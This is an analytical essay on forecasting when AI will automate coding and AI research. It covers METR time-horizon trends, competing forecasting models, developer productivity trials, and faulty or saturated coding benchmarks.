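The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. At four months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon moves the forecast date by less than five months.

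Kokotajlo suspects that METR gave its longer tasks to more skilled people, a bias the reanalysis could not rule out. If so, those tasks would take a typical expert longer than METR recorded, and AI's horizon has been growing faster than the chart shows. He also points out that the curve fitting can give a better agent a lower horizon. If an agent improves only on short tasks, its curve gets steeper and can cross 50% at a shorter length.

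### From time horizon to effective compute

The AI Futures Model extrapolates METR's time-horizon trend to a level of effective compute, whereas a simple extrapolation would extend it to a date. The model first estimates how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, and uses this to replace each AI model's release date with an amount of effective compute. It then extends the trend in horizon against effective compute until the horizon reaches the length that an automated coder (AC) would need. The simulation determines when a company reaches that level of effective compute.

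Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and the horizon doubles every four months, so each tenfold increase in compute brings three doublings. If the AC requires 10.7 more doublings, effective compute has to grow about 3,800-fold. At the current pace, that growth takes 43 months. It would take 29 months if AI assistance sped up research enough to bring a tenfold increase every eight months, and 86 months if investment slowed and a tenfold increase took two years.

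The required horizon also affects the model's results before the AC arrives. The model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which must match the present speedup of coding and reach 100% at the AC's level of effective compute. A longer required horizon stretches this curve, so AI does less of the coding at each point before the AC and speeds up research less.

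### Counting the doublings

In early 2026, the best 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. If an AC needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the distance is:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 1.17) ≈ 10.7 doublings

At four months each, these doublings take 43 months, which puts the AC in autumn 2029. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, n doublings take 4 × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q) months. The table applies this formula to the lengths forecasters have proposed.

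| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Months if every doubling takes 4 months | Months if each is 5% shorter than the last | Months if each is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 7.1 | 28 | 24 | 21 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 10.7 | 43 | 34 | 27 |
| Three working years | 12.3 | 49 | 37 | 29 |
| 125 working years | 17.7 | 71 | 48 | 34 |
| Tasks of any length | Unlimited | Never | 80 | 40 |

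If every doubling takes the same time, raising the required task length from a month to 125 years delays the AC by three and a half years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is only about a year, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A forecaster who expects doubling times to shrink therefore needs a much less precise estimate of the required length than one who expects them to stay constant.

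Using the 50% horizon instead of the 80% horizon would bring the date forward by 13 months, because the best 50% horizon in early 2026 was about 12 hours, only 7.4 doublings from a working year. That was about ten times the 80% horizon, twice the ratio METR had originally found. Readers of *METR Time Horizons*, a February 2026 post about the faster trend, noticed that the latest 80% horizons were still close to the earlier trend line while the 50% horizons had jumped above it. Noise in the 50% estimates might explain this, as at least one METR researcher suspected.

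### Whether doublings get easier

Kokotajlo argues for expecting time horizons to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. In his argument, a horizon of X means that a company would do better to use AI for coding tasks much shorter than X and to hire a person for tasks much longer than X. An AI that beat people at coding tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI will ever exist, the trend has to bend upward or jump at some point.

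This argument is sound if we accept the definition, but it doesn't show when the bend begins. When METR compared possible trends in March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Doublings have come faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo was inclined not to count this as the start of the bend, because progress sped up at the same time on other benchmarks, including some where he had no reason to expect a superexponential trend. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, was a more likely cause. Companies greatly expanded it from 2024, but they could not keep expanding it at the same pace once it took up most of their training compute.

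*METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted that the doubling time would lengthen toward seven months in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but a steady doubling time of 3.6 months is what exponential growth would produce.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, which complicates extrapolation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, which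 could explain part of the apparent acceleration but not the fast progress since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, all of it above 30 minutes.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If that is right, whether progress is superexponential depends on the measure chosen. A forecaster still has to estimate how much more effective compute AI needs before it can do all of a company's coding, and a curve fitted to tasks that take minutes or hours provides little evidence about tasks that take years.

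### How much the date depends on this choice

In a note for METR, Kwa found that changing one setting, how much easier each doubling gets, could move the AI Futures Model's AC date from 2028 to 2049. The late date comes from a plain exponential. This range is much wider than the table's because the model measures the difficulty of doublings in effective compute, which is projected to grow more slowly as the supply of chips, money and researchers tightens. Doublings that have not happened by the early 2030s therefore take much longer. Brendan Halstead, one of the model's developers, got January 2040 when he made each doubling just 1% easier than the last.

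Switching from superexponential to exponential growth delays the AC less for a forecaster who sets a lower required horizon. Lifland's central estimate of that horizon was about 125 years, and Kokotajlo's was three years. With Kokotajlo's settings, the switch delayed the AC only from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used the recent doubling time of about four months. He doubted that this was a fair test, because someone who rejects superexponential growth must mean something else by a horizon and might need a different requirement as well.

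The same setting also changes the takeoff forecast. Kwa noticed in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that the time from AC to superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to over four when he switched from making each doubling 10% easier than the last to making all doublings equally hard. Halstead attributed most of the increase to AC arriving later, when compute grows more slowly.

### Kwa's simpler model

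Kwa thought that time horizon was too poorly defined to determine such an influential setting, so he built a model without it. His has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and treats AI research as a single kind of work instead of separating coding from research taste. The share of research tasks that AI can do, f, depends directly on effective compute E:

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E₅₀/E)^v)

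E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is how quickly automation spreads. The fraction f of tasks that AI does approaches 1 but never reaches it. People do the rest, so research labor becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive.

Kwa guessed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. At the midpoint of 37.5%, AI could do 0.6 tasks for each one it could not. At 99%, that ratio is 99, which is 165 times higher, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^(1/v) to get there. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, and its midpoint gives a factor of about two million. His starting growth rates were 5-fold a year for software efficiency and 2.6-fold for compute, or 13-fold combined. At that rate, effective compute would grow two-million-fold in 5.7 years, and AI would reach 99% in autumn 2031. The low end of his range for 1/v moves that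 date to the start of 2029, and the high end moves it to spring 2034.

In the full simulation, automation speeds up research, but compute growth slows and further improvements get harder to find. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The result depends most on v and on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and much less on how labor and compute combine.

This date is close to Lifland's forecast for the AC, but Kwa's 99% covers all kinds of research, not only coding. Kwa deliberately made several pessimistic assumptions, including no superexponential growth and no way to substitute automated tasks for unautomated ones. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it.

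Lifland welcomed a model that did not depend on time horizon but thought it gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall uncertainty was greater than the model's. The ranges he gave for the model's parameters do not account for the possibility that its formulas are wrong. For example, the last few percent of research might be much harder to automate than the S-shaped curve implies.

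They also disagreed about whether speedups would narrow the forecast more than time horizons do. Kwa argued that even rough estimates were informative. If AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, when the horizon was about eight times as long, the same curve reaches 95% at a horizon of 14 years. Lifland's figure was far higher, at 125 years. Lifland answered that they had very little evidence about current speedups or their trend.

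The details of Kwa's example support Lifland's caution. The 37.5% automation figure came from an estimate that AI made coding labor 1.6 times as productive, but the AI Futures Project's median estimate was 1.8, which corresponds to 44% automation. Nobody had measured this multiplier well, and repeating the calculation with the slightly higher value cuts the required horizon from 14 years to about one, a difference of nearly four doublings.

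### The April 2026 update

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. After METR's January revision and results for three new models, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he required for the AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

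Cutting the required horizon to a third removes only 1.6 doublings. If every doubling takes the same time and the starting point is the same as before, Kokotajlo's old settings give 68 months and his new ones give 43. The lower requirement accounts for 6 of the 25 months saved, and the shorter doubling time accounts for the rest. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the lower requirement accounts for only 2 of the 13 months saved. Lifland's median moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's without any reported change to his required horizon.

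The two changes also rest on different kinds of evidence. METR's data directly support a doubling time of four months or less since 2024, but no data linked the quality of Opus 4.6 to a required horizon of one year instead of three. Kokotajlo was judging how useful the model was in practice, which is closer to estimating coding uplift than to reading METR's chart.

### Whether any finite horizon is enough

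Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an AC.

In principle, a finite horizon should be enough. A company's coding projects last months or a few years, so an AI that could reliably complete them would not need to manage a project lasting 125 years. Kwa thought even a three-year horizon was far more than AI would need to automate coding to the point where experiments and research taste became the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed with him about the 125 years.

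The argument for requiring a very long time horizon is that METR's tasks are tidier than a company's and don't depend on what an engineer has learned from years on the same codebase. An AI might need a horizon of several years on METR's tasks to manage a month-long project at a company. The required horizon therefore covers most of the difficulties that the benchmarks-and-gaps method listed separately. If two forecasters choose different horizons, they might be disagreeing about feedback, codebase size or tacit knowledge, and a reader can't tell which from the model.

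Comparisons with real work give a rough idea of the size of this allowance. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate that 80% horizons on the companies' own work were 33 to 41 times shorter than those extrapolated from METR's trend. At that ratio, an AC that had to complete month-long company projects would need a horizon of about 2.6 to 3.3 working years on METR's scale, close to Kokotajlo's original requirement. But Naam also found that the gap was widening, and if that continues as AI improves, the required horizon will keep rising too.

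Uneven performance across tasks is a more serious problem than task length. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, so running it again would not have helped. If later systems' failures are also concentrated in particular kinds of work, an AI with a one-year average horizon could still be unable to do some coding tasks that take a person a day, and a company would have to keep engineers for them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a failure of this kind from the November update, in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. That task tests judgment more than coding, so the result is better evidence about automating research than about the AC.

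Any particular company probably has a finite requirement, but it would depend on the company's projects and the AI's weak points, and no one could look it up on METR's chart. Measuring such long horizons may also be infeasible. METR counts work as one task only if people could not easily split it into independent parts, but companies routinely split multi-year projects. Timing one person on a 2,000-hour task would take a year, during which AI's horizon would double about three times if the recent trend continued.

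## Field evidence on whether benchmark success means useful work

Some forecasters require a time horizon of a year or more for coding projects that last months, to allow for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. Several studies, most by METR, have measured parts of that difference. Some had people judge code that AI agents wrote for real projects, and others timed developers working with and without AI.

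### Code that passes the tests

Most coding benchmarks grade an agent by running tests on its code. Tests take little effort to run, but they check only what the code does. A project's developers also care whether other people can read and maintain the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and its code passed those tests in 38% of attempts. METR left out attempts in which the agent found the original solution online.

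METR's reviewers then read 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and found none ready to use. Four had passed all the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong in a way those tests had missed.

The reviewers estimated that a developer would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of those four, and 42 minutes on average across all 15. By these figures, an agent that never produced an acceptable change could still have cut the work from 78 minutes to 42. But the estimates are rough, and the reviewers had the finished human version for comparison, which makes missing pieces much easier to spot.

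In METR's later study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers who decide what goes into three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each request. The main sample covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5.

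Because maintainers' judgments vary, METR also had them review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated that rate as 100% and scaled the AI results to match. On that scale, the share of issues for which maintainers would merge the AI's change was on average 24 percentage points below the share for which the change passed the tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed.

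The maintainers had substantial objections as well as minor ones. METR also tried counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the AI changes still passed only about half as often as they did under automatic grading. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the issue or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

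Test scores alone would overstate the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, compared with 51 for 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its changes. Much of the improvement in test scores came from issues where 3.7 Sonnet's code failed the tests and Opus 4's code passed but was badly written.

The agents may still be capable of meeting the maintainers' standards. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their changes after a review. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. But the study does show that a score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues without help.

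### Missing context and missing feedback

People who work on a project for years learn things that no task description contains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes a small test of how much this knowledge matters. METR gave issues from one of its own codebases to both outside contractors and the staff who maintained the code. On the four issues with times for both groups, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the staff.

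AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' completion times would predict, but the maintainers' times predicted their success poorly. One issue required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, while the agents failed all of their roughly 30 attempts.

METR bases its time horizons mainly on contractors' times. At these ratios, an agent with a one-hour horizon could match only about 3 to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the code. An AI company that wants to replace its own engineers needs to compare agents with people who know the code. But four issues are too few to establish the ratio, and it could shrink if companies write down more of what their engineers know.

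The same paper looked at what it calls messier tasks, with features such as an environment that changes while the agent works, limited resources, or a risk that one mistake will ruin the result. Agents did worse on these than on cleaner tasks but improved at a similar pace on both. This is reassuring for forecasters, because a fixed lag is much easier to allow for than a growing one. But every task in METR's suite was scored automatically, so even the messiest were tidier than much of the work at a company.

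Agents had particular trouble when they lacked feedback. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length asked agents to work out a hidden function that they had to probe sparingly. Without an easy way to check their answers, the agents often couldn't tell whether they were right. AI 2027's forecasters had to guess how long this problem would take to overcome. METR's results confirm that the problem exists but don't show how many months overcoming it would take.

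### What the developer trials imply

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that tests the whole step from benchmark score to labor uplift, including the time people spend instructing the AI and checking its results. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI use.

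Benchmark results at the time gave reason to expect that AI would help the developers. The best models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers mainly used, had a time horizon of about an hour. The tasks in the trial took two hours on average. Economists predicted that AI would cut completion times by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

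Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). That is a labor uplift of about 0.84, so a forecaster who had used benchmark scores to predict a speedup would have got the direction wrong. The developers could have ignored the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, but they misjudged whether it would, and still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

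The time spent instructing an agent and checking its work helps explain how a capable agent can slow a developer down. Suppose a developer gives every task to an agent, spends 20% of the task's usual time on instructions and checking, and does the task by hand if the agent's work is unusable. If half of the agent's attempts are usable, the average task takes 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 of its usual time, a speedup of 1.43. If reviewers would reject half of those successes, only a quarter of attempts are usable, and the average task takes 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95 of its usual time, a speedup of 1.05. If instructions and checking also take 30% of the usual time instead of 20%, the average task takes 1.05 times its usual time, so the agent makes the developer slower.

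This example assumes that rejected work is worthless, which is too pessimistic. The 18 tasks in METR's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from this trial. The test's repair estimates suggested that developers could save almost half their time, but the trial found no such saving. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because developers in the trial mostly worked with AI inside a code editor instead of handing over whole tasks. Still, they show that even a careful human grade of finished code can be a poor guide to how much time a developer will save.

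Becker and colleagues found that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also large and mature, averaging more than a million lines of code, so the result is compatible with substantial speedups in work on new or unfamiliar code. Some AI research is closer to that kind of work, since it involves quick experiments on new code.

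Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) ran a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, a speedup of 1.04. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group, so both include zero effect.

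The true speedups were probably larger. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, and such tasks would have raised the average speedup considerably. Some developers also worked on something else while they waited for an agent, which made the time records less reliable.

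METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The change in direction from the first trial to the second is consistent with the rise in benchmark scores and time horizons during 2025. However, the two trials can't be used to estimate how much uplift each doubling of the time horizon brings, because the second trial's result depends too much on who took part and which tasks they submitted.

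### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Observational studies don't require persuading people to give up AI. Epoch AI studied the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. For each merged pull request, three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Epoch took the median estimate, then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

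In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the days in the data produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. That 2% was only two days out of 101, so the third quarter of 2025, with 422 days and a share of 0.7%, is a better starting point. The share has grown a lot since then, but even in the latest quarter about 75% of days produced less than 12 hours' worth of work.

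The three language models agreed closely on which changes were larger, but on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The trend in the estimates is therefore more reliable than their absolute size. If the models consistently overestimate the time by a factor of two, many of the 24-hour days were really 12-hour days, but the share of very productive days would probably still have risen.

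Converting these hours into labor uplift is also difficult because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code. Each document or piece of code takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. If AI makes coding twice as fast and the engineer still divides the day equally, the engineer produces four documents and eight pieces of code.

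The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5. The increase in value lies between these figures, at about 1.41 if value is the square root of the product of documents and code. If coding becomes five times as fast and the other assumptions stay similar, the two speedups become 1.67 and 3, and value rises by a factor of 2.24.

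A takeoff model requires the increase in the value of engineers' work, but Epoch AI measured the work engineers now do in a day with AI. Epoch notes that its estimates are therefore only an upper bound on the time engineers saved. Without AI, the Codex team would have written less code or built something simpler, rather than writing the same code more slowly.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate time savings from 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, depending on the person. The person with the largest estimated saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, which METR's trials of single tasks would not capture.

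METR also asked one staff member about eight pieces of completed work. Without AI, this person would not have done about half of them, which made up 47% of the estimated time. If that extra work were worth nothing, a fourfold time saving would be only a 2.1-fold gain in useful output. In practice the extra work has some value, but usually less than work people would have done without AI.

The trials probably understate AI's labor uplift, and the transcripts probably overstate it. The later trial left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most, while the transcripts include only tasks for which people chose to use AI. Labor uplift for similar developers in early 2026 was probably between the later trial's few percent and the transcripts' several-fold savings. That range is too wide to calibrate a takeoff model, and even a precise figure would apply to software developers in general, not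 to AI researchers.

### Months of work on easily checked software

Ryan Greenblatt argued the opposite in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), saying that METR's time horizons greatly understate what AI can do on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need new ideas. He estimated the 50% horizon for such tasks at between a month and several years, or about 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. He had previously expected a ratio of about four.

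Part of his evidence came from two large software projects that he gave to AI agents, each of which would take people 3 to 30 years of labor. With one or two hours of his guidance and occasional reminders, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One resulting program was close to a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The code quality was low, which METR's maintainers also often complained about.

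Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write tests and then keep improving its program until it passes them. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test will reveal it. Companies can also use automatic checks to train models on this kind of work.

A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* doubted that these projects were really long tasks. The commenter argued that a large team could probably complete one by fixing failing tests one after another, even if each person knew little about the project and stayed only a few days. The team's code would be hard to maintain and have mistakes where the tests didn't cover it, which are roughly the same problems as in the AI's work. On this view, the relevant horizon is a few days or a week.

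Greenblatt broadly agreed, but he argued that AI with a one-week horizon in this sense could speed up research much more than AI with one in METR's sense. A company can divide a project into many short pieces and apply far more AI labor to them than the human labor it could hire. A takeoff model can reasonably use 3 to 12 months as the labor-equivalent for these particular projects. Putting that figure on METR's trend line would be a mistake, because METR tries to count only work that people could not easily split up.

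### Research decisions

How much this matters for takeoff depends on how much of AI research is easy to check. Redwood Research's examples of easily checked work include writing fast versions of fully specified experiments, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or a lot of judgment about what to try and how to interpret the results. Greenblatt expected that excellent performance on easily checked tasks alone would speed companies up moderately before something else held them back, though he was unsure how much of the work is easy to check.

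He also gave his agents the difficult AI research task of improving something that people had already optimized well. Success was easy to measure, but the agents made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. They weren't good at finding ideas or deciding which ones deserved more time, and they spent most of their effort on small adjustments. They also lost time waiting for many experiments to finish. The contrast with the software projects suggests that easy checking helps much less when progress depends on ideas.

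Benchmarks mostly don't test how well AI systems choose research ideas, though part of that skill can be tested. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But the systems were given the ideas, while a researcher also has to think of them, decide how much compute to give each one, and notice when a result is misleading.

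Multiplying coding scores by a fixed number cannot account for differences in research taste if the benchmark includes no decisions about what to investigate. Two systems with identical scores could differ greatly in research taste, and their adjusted scores would still be identical.

### Whether a constant discount could correct the scores

A discount is more plausible for coding itself. If the time horizon were always shorter on real work by the same factor, a forecaster could divide the benchmark horizon by that factor and keep the rest of the model. The table shows how much each reported ratio would move a forecast date if the horizon doubles every four months.

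| Comparison | Ratio to the benchmark horizon | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software tasks, as judged by Greenblatt | About 20 times longer | 17 months earlier |
| Typical internal tasks at AI companies, as judged by Greenblatt | 2 to 3 times shorter | 4 to 6 months later |
| Maintainers' decisions instead of tests, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 times shorter | 11 months later |
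| Maintainers' working times instead of contractors' | 5 to 18 times shorter | 9 to 17 months later |
| Companies' own work, as estimated by Naam | 33 to 41 times shorter | 20 to 21 months later |

These ratios measure different things and some overlap, so multiplying them together would be wrong. Greenblatt and Naam disagree by more than a factor of ten about company work, though some of the difference may be because Naam's figure is for the 80% horizon. Naam also found a widening gap, while Greenblatt saw no sign of rapid growth.

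How the discount changes over time matters more than its size, because a forecast date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Even a 40-fold discount is tolerable in a long-range forecast if it stays constant, but a growing discount lengthens the doubling time.

The evidence that the gap between benchmark success and useful work stays constant is mixed. METR's messier tasks improved about as fast as its cleaner ones. In METR's study of maintainers, merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. These results are compatible with a constant, growing or shrinking gap.

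The same study gives a separate ratio for each model:

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers' decisions | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

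METR warns that these horizons are unstable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. A discount estimated from one company's models could also be badly wrong for another's. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out within two months of each other, but maintainers rated GPT-5's code quality as substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

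Ratios also vary between kinds of work. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for using a computer through its visual interface are 40 to 100 times shorter.

Applying a constant discount to the score itself works even less well. Maintainers would have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests, so a forecaster might halve every score. An agent that passed every test would then have a corrected score of 50%, and no later improvement could raise it. Halving the success rate also cuts the benefit by more than half in the earlier example with 20% checking time, where the gain in speed fell from 43% to 5%. If the success rate were 90%, halving it would reduce the speedup from 3.3 times to 1.33 times.

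A better correction would use separate estimates for different kinds of work and combine them according to how researchers spend their time. Suppose 20% of a researcher's time goes to easily checked coding that AI makes ten times as fast, 40% to other engineering that it makes 1.2 times as fast, and 40% to decisions that it doesn't speed up at all. The whole job then takes 0.02 + 0.33 + 0.40 = 0.75 of the original time, a speedup of 1.33. Doing the easily checked coding instantly would raise the speedup only to 1.36, while making the other engineering twice as fast would raise it to 1.61.

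Those shares are invented, and a company would have to measure its own. It would also have to repeat the measurements as models improve, because the causes of the gap are unlikely to shrink at the same rate. Better instructions and training could soon fix missing documentation or bad formatting, but Greenblatt thinks AI's judgment is improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

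## Saturated benchmarks and company risk thresholds

Forecasters can discount a benchmark score for real work only while the score still distinguishes between models. By 2026, agents had reached the top of the scale on many benchmarks that forecasters and AI companies relied on. On a saturated benchmark, a system that can barely pass every task gets the same score as one that could do much harder work.

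### What a perfect score establishes

A perfect score sets a lower bound on ability. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 39 tasks in the corrected version of CORE-Bench. If those tasks were a random sample of similar work, the model's true success rate was at least 93%, with 95% confidence. At 93%, an agent would complete ten such tasks in a row only about half the time.

The bound applies only to the kind of task the benchmark contains. It can't be used to estimate the rate of further progress, because the score stays at the ceiling however fast AI improves. The distance to full automation and the speedup multiplier both depend on work the benchmark leaves out.

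Scores become hard to interpret well before they reach 100%. If success follows a logistic curve, going from 95% to 98% takes as much improvement in ability as going from 50% to 72%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, those three points are only 15 tasks, so a few faulty tasks could hide the improvement. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that many of the cybersecurity tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April, were close to saturated. Their scores gave little sign that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder tests.

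### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects, and the hidden tests come from the developers' own fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, even though three experts had checked every task before the benchmark came out.

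Most of the faulty tests rejected correct code. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a model that solved the problem using a different name would fail. In another, the description covers one of three bugs that the original developers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

The audit implies about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every fair task and no faulty ones would score about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A forecaster who plotted those scores would have seen progress slowing, while METR's 50% time horizon more than tripled over roughly the same period. The faults also affect the grading of AI 2027's forecast. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, slightly more than a model could have scored on fair tasks alone.

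Leaked solutions, by contrast, raise scores. The projects are public, so their code and release notes end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a later release of the software that introduced the parameter the tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

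Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, in April 2026. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, the model passed about 470. At most 418 tasks were fair by OpenAI's audit, so the model must have passed at least 50 faulty ones. It could have guessed the unstated details or remembered them, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some faults make tasks easier because the tests check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The 57-point rise therefore combines real progress with an unknown amount of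 error, so it would be a poor basis for a growth rate in a takeoff model.

### The inference to automated research by 2028

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, used benchmarks like these in *Automating AI Research* to forecast when AI research will need no humans. He defined this as a leading model being able to train its own successor without help. He put the chance at 30% by the end of 2027 and 60% or more by the end of 2028.

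His argument has four main premises. AI can now do most software engineering. It is also good at the technical skills specific to AI research. Most AI research consists of this kind of engineering and rarely needs radical new ideas. And these abilities will keep improving, partly because companies are investing enormous sums in automating AI research.

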